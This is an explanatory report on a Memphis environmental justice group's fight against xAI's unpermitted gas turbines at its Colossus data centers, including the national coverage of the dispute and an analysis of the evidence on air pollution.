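# The Memphis campaign against xAI's data center and the national debate over AI's energy use

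## What was the fight between Memphis Community Against Pollution and xAI about?

Memphis Community Against Pollution (MCAP) is a small environmental justice group in Memphis, Tennessee, that works to reduce what its members see as an unfair burden of pollution on poor and minority communities. Since the summer of 2024 it has campaigned against the gas turbines that power Colossus, the data centers that Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company xAI built to train and run its chatbot, Grok. (SpaceX now owns xAI and has renamed it SpaceXAI.) When the first site, Colossus 1, opened, it needed far more electricity than the local grid could deliver, so xAI made up the difference by burning natural gas beside the building. It did this without an air permit, a few miles from the historically Black neighborhood of Boxtown. MCAP and its allies called this illegal and dangerous, while xAI and its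 supporters in local government and business said it was lawful and temporary, and pointed to the tax revenue.

### The group and the neighborhood

Justin J. Pearson co-founded Memphis Community Against Pollution (MCAP) in 2020 as Memphis Community Against the Pipeline, according to Anthropocene Alliance's *Talking Environmental Justice with Tennessee Legislator Justin J. Pearson*. Another co-founder was Kathy Robinson, a fourth-generation resident of southwest Memphis. The pipeline was the Byhalia Connection, a 49-mile crude oil line that Valero and Plains All American wanted to run through Black neighborhoods and over the aquifer that supplies the city's drinking water. A company representative described the route as "a point of least resistance." According to Broken Ground's *Lesson 2* (2022), a podcast episode about the fight, the phrase came from an answer about engineering. Residents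 took it as a description of themselves, and it brought new people into the campaign. The companies canceled the project in 2021.

Justin Pearson is now a state representative whose district includes Boxtown. His brother KeShaun, who also got his start in the pipeline fight, runs MCAP. Inside Climate News' *In South Memphis, Elon Musk's Colossus Operated Gas Turbines Without Appropriate Permits* identified Justin as president of MCAP's board in July 2025. One of xAI's loudest elected critics was therefore also an officer of the group opposing it, which matters when news stories quote both brothers.

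People freed from slavery founded Boxtown in the 1860s, and it is named for the railroad boxcar material they used to fortify their houses. Memphis annexed it around 1970 with a promise of water and sewers, but many homes waited years for both. Wittenberg (2025) reported in the E&E News article *"How come I can't breathe?"* that the median household income in Boxtown's ZIP code was $36,000 and that more than 17 industrial plants there released enough toxic pollution to require federal registration. The wider industrial zone includes an oil refinery, a steel mill, a gas-fired power plant, and a retired coal plant and its ash.

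University of Memphis researchers estimated in 2013 that the cancer risk from 13 airborne carcinogens in southwest Memphis was four times the national average, according to Tennessee Lookout's *Inside the Memphis Chamber of Commerce's push for Elon Musk's xAI* (2025). Campaigners often cite that figure against xAI, but it predates the company by a decade, so it is evidence only of the pollution residents breathed before the turbines arrived. Both of the Pearsons' grandmothers died of cancer in their sixties, and KeShaun blames the industry that was there before xAI.

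### How Colossus 1 arrived

The Greater Memphis Chamber of Commerce courted xAI in the spring of 2024. Its president, Ted Townsend, told Wittenberg that he and the head of Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the local utility, signed nondisclosure agreements and worked out a plan with the company in private. They steered it to an empty Electrolux oven factory, and the chamber announced the deal on June 5. Yolanda Cooper-Sutton, the councilwoman for the district, said in Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer* (2024) that she learned of it from the evening news. KeShaun Pearson heard slightly earlier. He said in Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The Promise of "The Peace of Plenty"* that Mayor Paul Young told him Musk was bringing a data center at the end of an hour-long discussion about an environmental justice plan.

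No elected body had to vote on xAI's plans, because the company asked for no tax incentives and the site already had industrial zoning. Bobby White, the chamber's head of government affairs, told the local newsroom MLK50 that a private business investing its own money has no duty to "come knock on your door" and report on its plans. That seems right for zoning and subsidies, but it does not cover the turbines, because the Clean Air Act's permit process requires public notice even when a project is privately funded.

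xAI's money mattered to Memphis, which was shrinking. The chamber advertised a $12 billion investment. By spring 2025 the county was taxing xAI on $2.2 billion, which still meant about $33 million a year for the city and county and made the company their second-largest taxpayer after FedEx, MLK50 reported. xAI expected more than $100 million by the following year. White argued that turning the company away would only have sent it and its taxes to nearby Mississippi. City councilman Edmund Ford Sr. said the project "may be the best thing that happened to Memphis," according to the Washington Examiner's *Memphis leaders excited about revenue from xAI but lawsuit looms*.

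### The power arithmetic

The factory's substation could supply 8 megawatts (MW) immediately. xAI wanted 150 MW for its first 100,000 or so chips, which MLGW estimated was enough to power 100,000 homes. The board of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies the region, also had to vote on any request above 100 MW.

By late August 2024, MLGW was delivering 50 MW, and the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit law group, had counted at least 18 turbines on the site. Its letter to the county, *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (2024), lists four turbines of 16 MW each and 14 smaller ones, reportedly of 2.5 MW each, for a total of 99 MW. With the 50 MW from the grid, that makes 149 MW, almost exactly what xAI had asked for. The first batch of turbines therefore seems to have substituted for grid power that had not yet arrived.

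In September, Musk announced that he would double the number of chips to 200,000, which would need about 300 MW at the same power per chip. By the following spring, xAI had 35 turbines on the site with a combined capacity of about 421 MW. (Wittenberg's comparison to 280,000 homes gives 420 MW, using MLGW's figure for power per home.) A plant with spare units runs below its capacity, but xAI had still installed turbines with nearly three times the capacity it had first requested from the grid.

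Data centers of this size typically wait years for a grid connection while utilities check that other customers will not suffer. TVA had reason to check because it had resorted to rolling blackouts during winter storms in 2022. Waiting would have delayed xAI, which had launched only in July 2023, well behind OpenAI, and needed power to train its models. When Musk introduced the third version of Grok in February 2025, he said the company was using generators "until we can get the utility power to come in." xAI boasts that it built Colossus in 122 days, and Taft (2025), in *Despite Protests, Elon Musk Secures Air Permit for xAI*, attributed that speed partly to the mobile turbines.

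The race explains why xAI generated its own electricity onsite better than it explains the missing permit. Skipping the permit was a separate decision from skipping the queue for a grid connection. Wittenberg pointed out that other data center companies have applied for permits for the same make and model of turbine before starting construction.

### Air permits and the 364 days

The Clean Air Act requires an air permit before anyone builds or runs a large fixed source of pollution. In Memphis, the Shelby County Health Department issues these permits. Its staff review what the equipment could emit, set limits, require pollution controls, and take public comment. A company that runs turbines without a permit avoids both the controls and the public comment process.

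The case for xAI depended on a time limit. The Act requires permits for "stationary sources" but not for "nonroad engines," which include some portable engines that stay at one site for less than a year. In August 2024 the health department said that it had no authority over xAI's turbines because they were mobile and it regulated such machines only after 364 days in one place. Its director, Michelle Taylor, had asked the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a statement to that effect, and her comment that one "would be advantageous to all parties concerned" suggests that she already had an answer in mind.

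SELC's lawyers replied that the statute's definition of a nonroad engine excludes any engine subject to the federal performance standards for new pollution sources. Those standards cover turbines that take in more than 10 million British thermal units of fuel energy per hour, and each 16 MW turbine takes in about 155 million. The standards also count a turbine on a trailer as stationary, provided that it does not propel itself while working. If all this holds, it doesn't matter how long the turbines stay on the site. The lawyers could not confirm the model of the 14 smaller machines, but estimated that each takes in about 25 million units per hour, also above the threshold.

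This is a strong argument, and as of May 2025 neither the county nor xAI had offered a legal answer to it. John Walke and Bruce Buckheit, former EPA lawyers and enforcement officials with no part in the case, told Wittenberg that xAI needed permits, though Walke now works for an environmental group. Buckheit added that xAI planned to keep seven of the machines permanently, and that a permanent power plant isn't exempt from permits in its first year.

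### The campaign

SELC sent its letter on August 26, 2024, on behalf of MCAP, the environmental justice group Young, Gifted & Green, and two branches of the Sierra Club. KeShaun Pearson's signature came first. The groups asked the health department to shut the turbines down until xAI had a permit, as the department had done in 2021 with another business that lacked one. The department did not shut them down, and in January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines it planned to keep.

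MCAP's own work was mostly organizing. In March 2025 it held a public question session with the mayor, which nobody from xAI attended. It also pressed the county commission to ask for a public hearing on the permit, which the rules did not normally require. On March 31, commissioners passed a resolution requesting the hearing, and Taylor agreed to hold it.

Meanwhile SELC had arranged a flight over the site with the aviation group SouthWings. The photographs, released on April 9, showed 35 turbines, while the application listed 15. Young, relaying what others had told him, answered that only 15 were running and the rest were spares. In a written reply to MLK50, he said he had been told that the number was below 15 and that the company was winding the turbines down as grid power arrived. SELC sent up a second plane, this time with a thermal camera, and found 33 of the turbines giving off significant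 heat.

The thermal images cast serious doubt on the official account just before the hearing. A thermal image captures one moment, so it cannot show how hard a turbine is working or how many hours it runs in a year. xAI could in principle have started more machines between the mayor's statement and the flight, but that would have meant it was increasing its turbine use rather than winding it down.

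Hundreds of people came to Fairley High School on April 25. Brent Mayo, xAI's local representative, read a statement promising "the lowest-emitting facility in the country" and left before the public comments began. Every commenter opposed the permit, according to *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which is an interested party. Alexis Humphreys of Boxtown held up her asthma inhaler and asked why she could not breathe at home. Taylor said her office had learned of the turbines only when SELC asked for a copy of the permit, and she blamed old zoning and racism for the number of polluters in the area.

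The NAACP, the national civil rights organization, then took the lead on the legal threats. On May 29 it wrote to the health department and MLGW demanding an emergency shutdown. On June 17 SELC, now acting for the NAACP, sent xAI a 60-day notice of intent to sue, which the Clean Air Act requires before private parties can go to court. xAI told the Associated Press that its temporary units complied "with all applicable laws" (Sainz, 2025, *Elon Musk is spending billions on an enormous supercomputer facility in Memphis*). News stories often treat these groups as one, but they had different roles. MCAP organized residents, SELC provided the lawyers and the aircraft, and the NAACP was the client for both the threatened suit and the one it filed in 2026 over turbines in Mississippi.

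On July 2 the health department granted the permit for 15 turbines. The permit required selective catalytic reduction, which removes nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help form smog, from the exhaust. The permitted turbines should emit about 2 parts per million of NOx, compared with 9 to 25 for the models on the site that spring. The NAACP's Abre' Conner said she was glad of the added accountability, but KeShaun Pearson called the decision a failure to protect residents. The chamber described the turbines as backup power, while SELC objected that the permit let xAI run them around the clock.

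Officials gave two reasons for setting the objections aside, according to the Memphis Flyer. They said that the temporary turbines were not relevant to an application for permanent ones, and that the department had no legal basis to refuse an otherwise lawful permit because a neighborhood was already polluted. The second reason bears directly on MCAP's main complaint, because an agency that judges each plant separately can lawfully approve every one and still leave Boxtown with 17 plants. SELC's Patrick Anderson disputed the first reason, arguing that xAI's emissions were too high for the minor-source permit it had sought and required a stricter major-source permit.

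xAI removed the unpermitted turbines. SELC's timeline places their removal after the June notice, so the threat of a lawsuit may have contributed, but the chamber had already said in the spring that some would leave as grid power arrived. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) reports that a satellite image from July 1, the day before the department issued the permit, still showed at least 24 turbines, at least nine more than the permit allowed.

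SELC appealed on July 16 for the NAACP and Young, Gifted & Green. In December 2025, after a seven-hour hearing, the local air pollution board dismissed the appeal as moot without ruling on whether the turbines had ever been legal. A month later, the EPA stated that even temporary turbines need permits (NAACP, 2026). By then xAI was running a new set of unpermitted turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, for Colossus 2.

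## How did a local dispute become a national symbol of AI's energy demands?

National reporters were in Memphis within weeks of SELC's first letter, and over the next year many of the largest American news organizations covered the dispute. They reported mostly the same facts but disagreed about what Memphis was an example of.

### From city hall to the national press

NPR's story came first, in September 2024, soon after Musk announced that Colossus was running. Dara Kerr's report, which Michigan Public carried, was mostly about a broken process that had left the city council uninformed. The chamber declined to answer her questions, and the utility refused NPR's request for its contracts with xAI because the requester was not a Tennessee citizen. KeShaun Pearson drove her through Boxtown and said that xAI hadn't considered its neighbors worth talking to. The idea of Memphis as a symbol was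 there almost from the start, since Kerr also wrote that the data center could be a "test case" for AI's advances and their unintended consequences.

The New York Times' *Memphis Community Resists Musk's Supercomputer*, by Ivan Penn and Kate Conger, ran in print on November 7, 2024, and gave more attention to the electricity supply. Residents told the reporters that xAI was straining the local grid as well as adding to the pollution, and TVA had not yet approved the company's request for power. The focus on electricity made the story more relevant to other places, since any AI company could cause a power shortage in any city. KeShaun Pearson's complaint, quoted in Environmental Health News' *Memphis residents push back against Musk's new supercomputer project*, was still about "a history of a lack of transparency."

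The turning point was probably Wittenberg's article for POLITICO's E&E News on May 1, 2025, six days after the permit hearing. She wrote that the dispute "could become a national test case" for AI, because utilities across the country were struggling to supply data centers with power and often left them to find their own. SELC's Amanda Garcia told her that other companies were watching what xAI did. Wittenberg also obtained a letter that a regional EPA official had written to the county days before the 2024 election, asking for more information about the turbines and suggesting air monitoring, which the county had not set up.

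Television networks picked up the story that month. Paddison and Marsh's CNN story, *Elon Musk brought 'the world's biggest supercomputer' to Memphis*, placed the dispute in the context of the Trump administration's cuts to environmental justice programs. Erika Sugarmon, a county commissioner, told CNN that Memphis should be a warning to other communities. In NBC News' *Up against Musk's Colossus supercomputer, a Memphis neighborhood fights for clean air*, Mayor Young called the project "a tremendous opportunity." In June, an Associated Press report on the NAACP's threat to sue, reprinted by outlets including Fortune (2025), put a national civil rights organization at the center of the story. When the county granted the permit in July, Kerr (2025) covered the dispute again for The Guardian in *Elon Musk's xAI gets permit for methane gas generators*, with a subheading that described the data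 center as "near Black residents."

Race was most prominent in Andrew R. Chow's *'We Are the Last of the Forgotten'*, which TIME published on August 13. Austin Dalgo, a South Memphis doctor, told Chow that nobody would have allowed the turbines beside the city's famous children's hospital and called their location part of a legacy of environmental racism. Chow contrasted the industry's talk of curing cancer with the burden that may fall on "actual people." The magazine also commissioned a satellite analysis of the air. It disclosed that Tarbell Grants, which funds journalism about AI, had supported the work.

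In the summer of 2025, Memphis columnist Tom Jones still called the dispute "a largely unknown controversy," but it soon drew wider attention. In November, the architecture essay *The Mississippi Colossus* (Cardoso Llach, 2025) used Boxtown as its opening example of how the AI race reshapes American landscapes. In January 2026, the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, profiled KeShaun Pearson.

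### Five explanations that don't quite fit together

The coverage offered five accounts of what had gone wrong: a secretive process, a shortage of grid power, environmental racism, Musk's way of doing business, and a precedent for the whole industry. Most stories combined several of these accounts, although they depend on different facts. The complaint about secrecy would apply even if the turbines had not polluted the air. The charge of environmental racism rests mainly on decades of zoning decisions that xAI had no part in, although the company chose to build where those decisions had concentrated industry.

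The last two accounts conflict. Kerr and Wittenberg both listed earlier environmental penalties or citations against Tesla, SpaceX and The Boring Company. Other companies also sought permits for the same turbines. Both facts suggest that the missing permit was typical of Musk, which would make it weaker evidence about AI companies in general. Garcia would answer that competitors copy whatever works. That's plausible, but the clearest copying reporters documented was by xAI itself. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* reports that a senior manager at the company described the Southaven turbines as a copy-and-paste of the first site.

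Other AI companies face the power shortage that led xAI to generate its own electricity in Memphis, though xAI's approach to getting permission was unusual. Data centers use 4 to 5 percent of US electricity, and an industry research institute projects 9 to 17 percent by 2030, according to Scientific American. Costa Samaras, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told the magazine that companies want to move as fast as possible because they lose potential revenue every day they are offline. Reader Supported News' *How Is Elon Musk Powering His Supercomputer?*, a repost of a New Yorker column, connected Memphis to the debate over how to supply the extra power. It cited researchers who thought that solar microgrids could power data centers of this size with existing technology, though nobody had yet built a microgrid that large.

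### Why the story traveled

All eight national headlines, including those from NPR and TIME, named Musk. None named Boxtown or mentioned electricity demand. Editors evidently expected the world's richest man to draw readers. In the articles themselves, Boxtown gave reporters a specific place to describe, with a history they could summarize in a sentence.

Photographs also helped draw national attention. SELC's thermal images turned a dispute about permit rules into one over photographs that contradicted the mayor. CNN published SELC's aerial and thermal pictures with Paddison and Marsh's story, and photographs from the same flights illustrate both Wittenberg's article and Cardoso Llach's essay. An advocacy group with a case to make had arranged those flights, but in early 2026 reporters used the method themselves. *'A different set of rules'*, which the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight produced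 with The Guardian, used thermal drone footage to show unpermitted turbines running in Southaven, and five other outlets republished it.

Wittenberg took her headline from the question Alexis Humphreys asked at the hearing while holding up her inhaler. Chow also opened with Humphreys, reporting that five days after Musk's company released Grok 4, she had her first severe asthma attack in 15 years. The opening is effective, but the timing is very weak evidence that the turbines caused the attack. A chatbot's release date does not show how much gas the turbines burned that week, and Humphreys had asthma long before xAI arrived.

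The people who appeared most regularly in the coverage came from MCAP. KeShaun Pearson appears in the NPR, New York Times, E&E, CNN, NBC, Guardian and TIME stories, and he is the first person Kerr quotes in The Guardian. Justin Pearson is in at least three of them. Their prominence reflects years of organizing, but also how little the other side said. xAI did not answer NPR, CNN or TIME. The utility referred Wittenberg's questions to the chamber, and the mayor was unavailable to her and to TIME, though he spoke to CNN and NBC. The chamber was more forthcoming, but it was hardly neutral. TIME found that xAI had become the chamber's biggest investor and that the company's name was on the chamber's main conference room.

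These stories offered less independent evidence of harm than their number might suggest. Humphreys and another resident, Easter Knox, appear in both Wittenberg's article and Chow's, and Sarah Gladney, who has a lung condition, spoke to both Wittenberg and CNN. E&E, CNN and TIME all used SELC's estimate, calculated from manufacturers' data, that the turbines could emit up to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Kerr wrote for both NPR and The Guardian.

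### Was it about Musk?

Some of xAI's supporters said that its opponents were motivated by dislike of Musk. KeShaun Pearson rejected this when CNN asked him about it. He said Southwest Memphis had fought for clean air, soil and water for years, and xAI "is not a new fight; this is the most recent." Residents had previously campaigned against the pipeline and against a medical sterilizing plant that released a carcinogen and later closed.

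The dates support him, since MCAP's founders were fighting the pipeline three years before xAI existed. So does the account of Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the turbines in Southaven and helped form a neighborhood group to oppose the noise and pollution. Logsdon, whose son had wanted to grow up to be like Musk, told Scientific American that she was neither anti-AI nor anti-Musk.

Still, campaigners made good use of Musk's involvement. At a protest in April 2025, Justin Pearson said that local leaders had sold residents' lungs and air "to the richest man in the world." His brother told Wittenberg that Musk represented an oligarchy familiar from Jim Crow, and students marched with signs reading "Elon XiPloits." TIME reports that protesters jeered at a Tesla Cybertruck that pulled up beside the march until its driver shouted that he was on their side. Dislike of Musk probably explains some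 of the attention that MCAP's objection to the turbines received, though not the objection itself. A less famous owner with the same 35 turbines might have had only local coverage.

### What the symbol leaves out

The first detail to become inaccurate was the data center's location. Colossus 1 stands in an industrial park. Kerr placed Boxtown one mile away and Wittenberg placed it three miles away, though they may just have measured from different points. Jones wrote that the project "is happening in Boxtown," and Cardoso Llach called the neighborhood the supercomputer's home. Justin Pearson told CNN that it was a gas plant "in the middle of a neighborhood." Smog-forming gases travel, so distance alone doesn't determine whether people are harmed, but people living three miles away face a different risk from people living next door.

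News coverage also tends to blur the older pollution with xAI's. All the longer stories mention the older pollution, and KeShaun Pearson's reply to CNN depends on it. But Kerr's NPR story and TIME both turned the familiar estimate of a fourfold cancer risk into a cancer rate, which readers would naturally take to mean the number of people who get the disease. CNN instead reported a risk 4.1 times the level the EPA considers acceptable. Readers who see these figures in a story about turbines could easily miss that they predate xAI.

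The local argument about money is the part of the dispute that fits least well into the national symbol. Tennessee has no income tax, so its cities and counties rely heavily on property taxes. According to TIME, the factory's previous owner, Electrolux, received $188 million in subsidies to move to Memphis, then announced after six years that it was closing and laying off 500 people. xAI did not ask for a property tax break. *Colossus*, a local series by The Daily Memphian, quotes a question that makes the case for the project: was the community better off without xAI, or with another $32 million for education, infrastructure and housing?

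That is a serious question in a poor and shrinking city, and Young tried to answer it for the people nearest the site. He proposed spending a quarter of xAI's property taxes within five miles of its data centers, and the city later adopted the plan, capped at $100 million. TIME reports that the idea pacified some Boxtown residents but quotes none of them. Justin Pearson, whom it does quote, compared the money to a bribe and said Boxtown should not have to accept pollution to get its potholes filled.

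Some of the other benefits proved less certain than the taxes. xAI had promised an $80 million plant to recycle wastewater, which would have reduced demand on the city's aquifer. Sarah Houston of the nonprofit Protect Our Aquifer at first called it a "huge step in the right direction." By the summer of 2026, xAI had paused construction on the partly finished plant. Scientific American found that local officials had never secured a binding agreement, and the city attorney acknowledged that Memphis was relying on goodwill.

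### Justin Pearson's run for Congress

National politicians picked up the story from the press. In July 2026, Representative Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, wrote to Musk about the turbines, citing the NBC News report from Memphis in his first footnote (Pallone, 2026).

By then Justin Pearson was running for Congress against Steve Cohen, the longtime Democratic incumbent in Tennessee's 9th District. Axios' *Data centers could charge key Dem primary fight* (2025) reports that he expected xAI to be "a significant part of our campaign." He said this at a Washington summit where the NAACP was planning playbooks for other communities facing data centers. While Justin campaigned, his brother KeShaun spent months traveling through Tennessee, Georgia, Mississippi and Arkansas to build a coalition from separate local fights.

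In May 2026 the state legislature split up the majority-minority Memphis district, and Cohen withdrew, according to Ballotpedia's *Brent Taylor won the Republican primary for Tennessee's redrawn 9th Congressional District* (2026). The new district ran about 200 miles east from the city through rural counties, then north toward Nashville. It leaned Republican, and 71 percent of its voters were new to the district, according to an Associated Press estimate published by CFJC Today.

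On August 3, the POLITICO profile *Anger Over Data Centers Is Fueling a New Political Movement* (Wittenberg, 2026) presented Pearson as one of the loudest voices in a national backlash. Three days later he won the Democratic primary with 65.7 percent of the vote to London Lamar's 24.3 percent. He took about 66 percent in Shelby County, which includes Memphis, and 65 percent elsewhere, according to Tennessee Firefly's *Tennessee Congressional District 9 Democratic Primary* (2026). His support was therefore about as strong far from the turbines as near them, though the totals don't show whether data centers influenced the vote.

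The backlash extended beyond his party. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) describes a Wisconsin Republican who attacked his opponent as "data center David Crowley" and a Wyoming Republican who won a primary after promising to stop data centers. Anna Greenberg, a Democratic pollster, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that data centers had become symbols of "everybody's issues with AI." She added that people's views depended largely on how close they lived to one, a problem for a candidate whose district now stretched far from Colossus.

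Coverage of the fall campaign varied in how much it emphasized the issue. *Will Trump's data centre reckoning boost Democrats in the midterms?* (Combs, 2026), an October article in a newspaper based in the United Arab Emirates, introduced Pearson as an outspoken critic of data centers and Musk. Closer to home, *In District 9, Pearson leverages nonpartisan agenda to close gap with Taylor* (Burgess, 2026) covered his appearance at a church rally in the small town of Bolivar and emphasized his appeal across party lines. *Mobilizing in a City Under Siege* (Bethune, 2026) listed "toxic data centers" among many local problems, including a militarized federal presence.

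Pearson lost to Brent Taylor, a Republican state senator, in a race the Associated Press called on November 5. Because the legislature had redrawn the district to favor a Republican, the result is poor evidence of what voters thought about data centers. The AP's report, *Republican Brent Taylor wins election to U.S. House* (2026), identified Pearson by the 2023 vote to expel him from the state legislature after a gun control protest and did not mention xAI.

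## How strong is the evidence that the turbines harmed the air?

Much of the national coverage relied on SELC's estimate that the 35 turbines at Colossus 1 could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of NOx a year. The estimate is good evidence that the turbines were a large source of pollution. Campaigners also said that the air in southwest Memphis got worse, that xAI was the cause, and that particular people fell ill as a result. Each of these claims needs separate evidence, and the evidence for each is weaker than for the one before it.

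### What the turbines could emit

SELC based its estimate on manufacturers' data, not on measurements at the site. The estimate is a "potential to emit," the most a source could release in a year given its equipment. Regulators use this figure because they have to decide which permit a plant needs before construction starts. They assume the plant runs at full power for all 8,760 hours of the year unless a permit sets a lower limit.

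To reach its NOx estimate, SELC must have assumed that the turbines ran at close to full power all year. At full power, 421 MW of turbines would generate about 3.7 million megawatt-hours in a year, so SELC's estimate comes to between 0.65 and 1.1 pounds of NOx per megawatt-hour. The manufacturers listed 9 to 25 parts per million of NOx in the exhaust, which is roughly 0.3 to 0.9 pounds per megawatt-hour for a turbine as efficient as the 16 MW model. (Smaller turbines burn more fuel for the same power, which may explain the top of SELC's range.) If SELC had assumed that the turbines ran half the time, they would have had to emit 1.3 to 2.2 pounds per megawatt-hour, far more than the manufacturers listed.

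xAI probably never ran them that hard. Its chips needed about 300 MW, of which the grid supplied 50 MW at first and later up to 150 MW. That would leave the turbines an average of 150 to 250 MW.

| Average output of the turbines | NOx per year at SELC's rates |
|---|---|
| 421 MW (full power all year) | 1,200 to 2,000 tons |
| 250 MW | 710 to 1,190 tons |
| 150 MW | 430 to 710 tons |

The estimates in the lower rows are rough, partly because gas turbines often run dirtier at part load. All 35 turbines were also on the site together for months, not a full year. But even 430 tons of NOx is more than three times 130 tons, the amount that the Southern Environmental Law Center ranked as Shelby County's ninth-largest source in its first letter to the county.

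The 130 tons was SELC's estimate for the 18 turbines it had counted by August 2024. By the following spring, xAI's capacity had grown about fourfold, while SELC's estimate had grown at least ninefold. Much of the difference came from the inputs. For the 14 smaller turbines, SELC had relied in 2024 on a press report of the model and its manufacturer's guarantee of very low emissions. A firmer estimate would require the turbines' fuel use and running hours.

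SELC also compared its estimate of the most xAI could emit with the actual emissions that other South Memphis plants, including the refinery and the power plant, had reported to the EPA. This makes xAI look worse than a like-for-like comparison would.

### The effect of pollution controls

xAI ran its first turbines without catalytic controls. Its consultant, Shannon Lynn, said that the company would install them only after the county approved its permit, according to Wittenberg. With these controls, the operator injects ammonia into the exhaust and a catalyst turns the NOx into nitrogen and water. Getting down to the expected 2 parts per million is a cut of 78 to 92 percent.

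Fifteen 16 MW turbines running all year at 2 parts per million would emit about 80 tons of NOx. That is close to the 87 tons the permit would allow, according to the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, which objected that xAI would still be one of the county's largest industrial sources. Per unit of electricity, though, the turbines would emit about a tenth of what SELC estimated for the earlier machines, so the Greater Memphis Chamber was right that the technology "dramatically reduces emissions." On these figures, xAI could have avoided about nine-tenths of the earlier machines' NOx by installing the controls first.

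xAI told the television station WREG that by the time of SELC's appeal it was running only the permitted turbines. If that is true, the uncontrolled pollution at Colossus 1 lasted about a year.

The turbines in Southaven were a much larger source. Pallone, using exhibits from the NAACP's lawsuit, wrote that they could emit about 5,000 tons of NOx a year and more than 40 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. These figures are also potentials to emit, for at least 1,445 MW of turbines. The NOx figure equals about 0.8 pounds per megawatt-hour, within the range of SELC's estimate for Memphis. At 2 parts per million, the same capacity would emit about 500 tons of NOx a year.

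### Did the air get worse?

South Memphis had not had a government air monitor for more than a decade, according to *Community air monitoring project finds South Memphis is regularly exposed* (Stephenson, 2026). As a result, there were no official readings from the neighborhood to compare before and after xAI arrived.

For TIME, Joshua Fu and Zhixu Sun of the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, used satellite data to compare nitrogen dioxide (NO2) levels before and after June 2024, screening out cloudy readings and adjusting for the weather. Average NO2 rose by 3 percent. Peak NO2 rose by 79 percent immediately around the data center and by 9 percent in Boxtown.

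A single high reading can raise the maximum sharply while barely changing the average. In a hypothetical series of 36 hourly readings, 35 are 10 units and one is 14. Raising the 14 to 25 increases the maximum by 79 percent and the average by 3 percent. A real series has thousands of hours, so one bad hour could not have raised its average that much. But the maximum is still a single reading, and it tends to be higher in whichever period has more hours of data.

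Sun argued that the peaks matter more than the average because high concentrations do more harm. That is a good reason to look at peaks, but the number of hours with high concentrations would be more informative than the highest concentration. TIME gave only percentages, which don't show whether pollution ever exceeded a health standard. Satellites measure NO2 in the whole column of air below them, not just at ground level. The 79 percent figure is for the area around an industrial site, while the figure for the neighborhood where people live is 9 percent.

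Jia, Titu and Batbaatar of the University of Memphis found in *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens* that the data center had made air pollution "only slightly worse." A 3 percent rise in average NO2 is also slight, so the two teams disagree less than the coverage suggests. They may have used different starting dates. The Mainstream's *Air Quality Shows Minimal Change After xAI Data Center Opens* (2025), a version of the same article, dates the start of operations to September 1, 2024. Turbines were already on the site that summer, so comparing the air before and after that date would count some of their pollution as background.

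Chunrong Jia, the lead researcher, had also modeled the turbines in April 2025, unpaid, at the request of the mayor's administration. He found that they did not threaten local air quality if xAI's information was accurate, according to The Daily Memphian's *Professor says xAI turbines don't affect air quality*. He used the company's application for 15 permanent turbines, so his result is weak evidence about the 35 machines then on the site. Jia described "huge uncertainty" in the modeling, TIME reported.

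### The city's tests

A contractor hired by the city tested the air at three locations over two days in June 2025. The city announced that none of the 10 pollutants measured had reached dangerous levels (De Chant, 2025, *Air quality tests around xAI's Memphis data center raise questions*). SELC's Amanda Garcia objected that the tests left out ozone, the main ingredient of smog. The omission matters for judging the air residents breathe, but an ozone reading near the turbines might not have revealed much about xAI's effect, because ozone forms as NOx reacts in sunlight, often many miles downwind.

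The placement of the equipment is a bigger problem. At one site in Whitehaven, the contractor put it against a brick wall to keep off the rain, according to the City of Memphis' *Area Air Monitoring Results* (2025). Rain also delayed the start, so the nominal 12-hour sample ran only from 10 a.m. to 8 p.m. The wind blew from the south and south-southwest, and Colossus 1 lies northwest of the site, so its exhaust would have blown away from the equipment. Clean results from such a test are very weak evidence that the turbines were harmless.

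### MCAP's monitors and the health department

In July 2025, Memphis Community Against Pollution (MCAP) announced its own $250,000 air quality study, with nine monitors. Its partner was the Center for Engagement, Environmental Justice, and Health INpowering Communities (CEEJH), a research and advocacy group based in Washington. CEEJH published part of the results in May 2026, and MCAP scheduled a livestream to release the air quality report on September 30, six days before a city council vote on data centers.

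The May results came from PurpleAir sensors, which are cheap fine-particle monitors, in Boxtown, Westwood/Whitehaven and Southaven. The Memphis Flyer reported that hourly readings from November 11, 2025, to March 11, 2026, were above 9 micrograms per cubic meter 62 percent of the time. At the Westwood/Whitehaven site, the figure was 75 percent. MLK50's *Southwest Memphis air monitors reveal no relief from elevated pollution, researchers find* (2026) put the figure for all the sites together at roughly 75 percent. A second type of monitor recorded ozone peaks above health standards about every five days, even though ozone is usually low in winter.

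The Shelby County Health Department objected to comparing a few months of readings with 9 micrograms, because that is the EPA's standard for a whole year and regulators apply it to three years of data. The department is right about the law, and an hour above 9 is not a violation. But the Westwood/Whitehaven site averaged above 15. To average 9 over a year, it would have to average less than 6 in the other eight months, which would be very clean air for an industrial district.

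The department's objection to the sensors themselves is harder to dismiss. PurpleAir sensors can read too high in cold, humid weather, and the highest readings came on cold, humid days. CEEJH's Vivek Ravichandran replied that his team had tested the sensors beside official monitors and used the EPA's correction formula. Stephenson reported that this test lasted a month, but the department wanted regular comparisons throughout the study, which would have shown whether the correction stayed accurate all winter.

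The department also said in June 2026 that no official monitor in the Memphis area had recorded levels above EPA standards that year. Ravichandran answered that the nearest county monitor is 15 to 20 miles from some South Memphis neighborhoods, and that pollution can vary from block to block. The official monitors show that the region as a whole met the standards in the first half of the year, but they could easily miss a problem in Boxtown.

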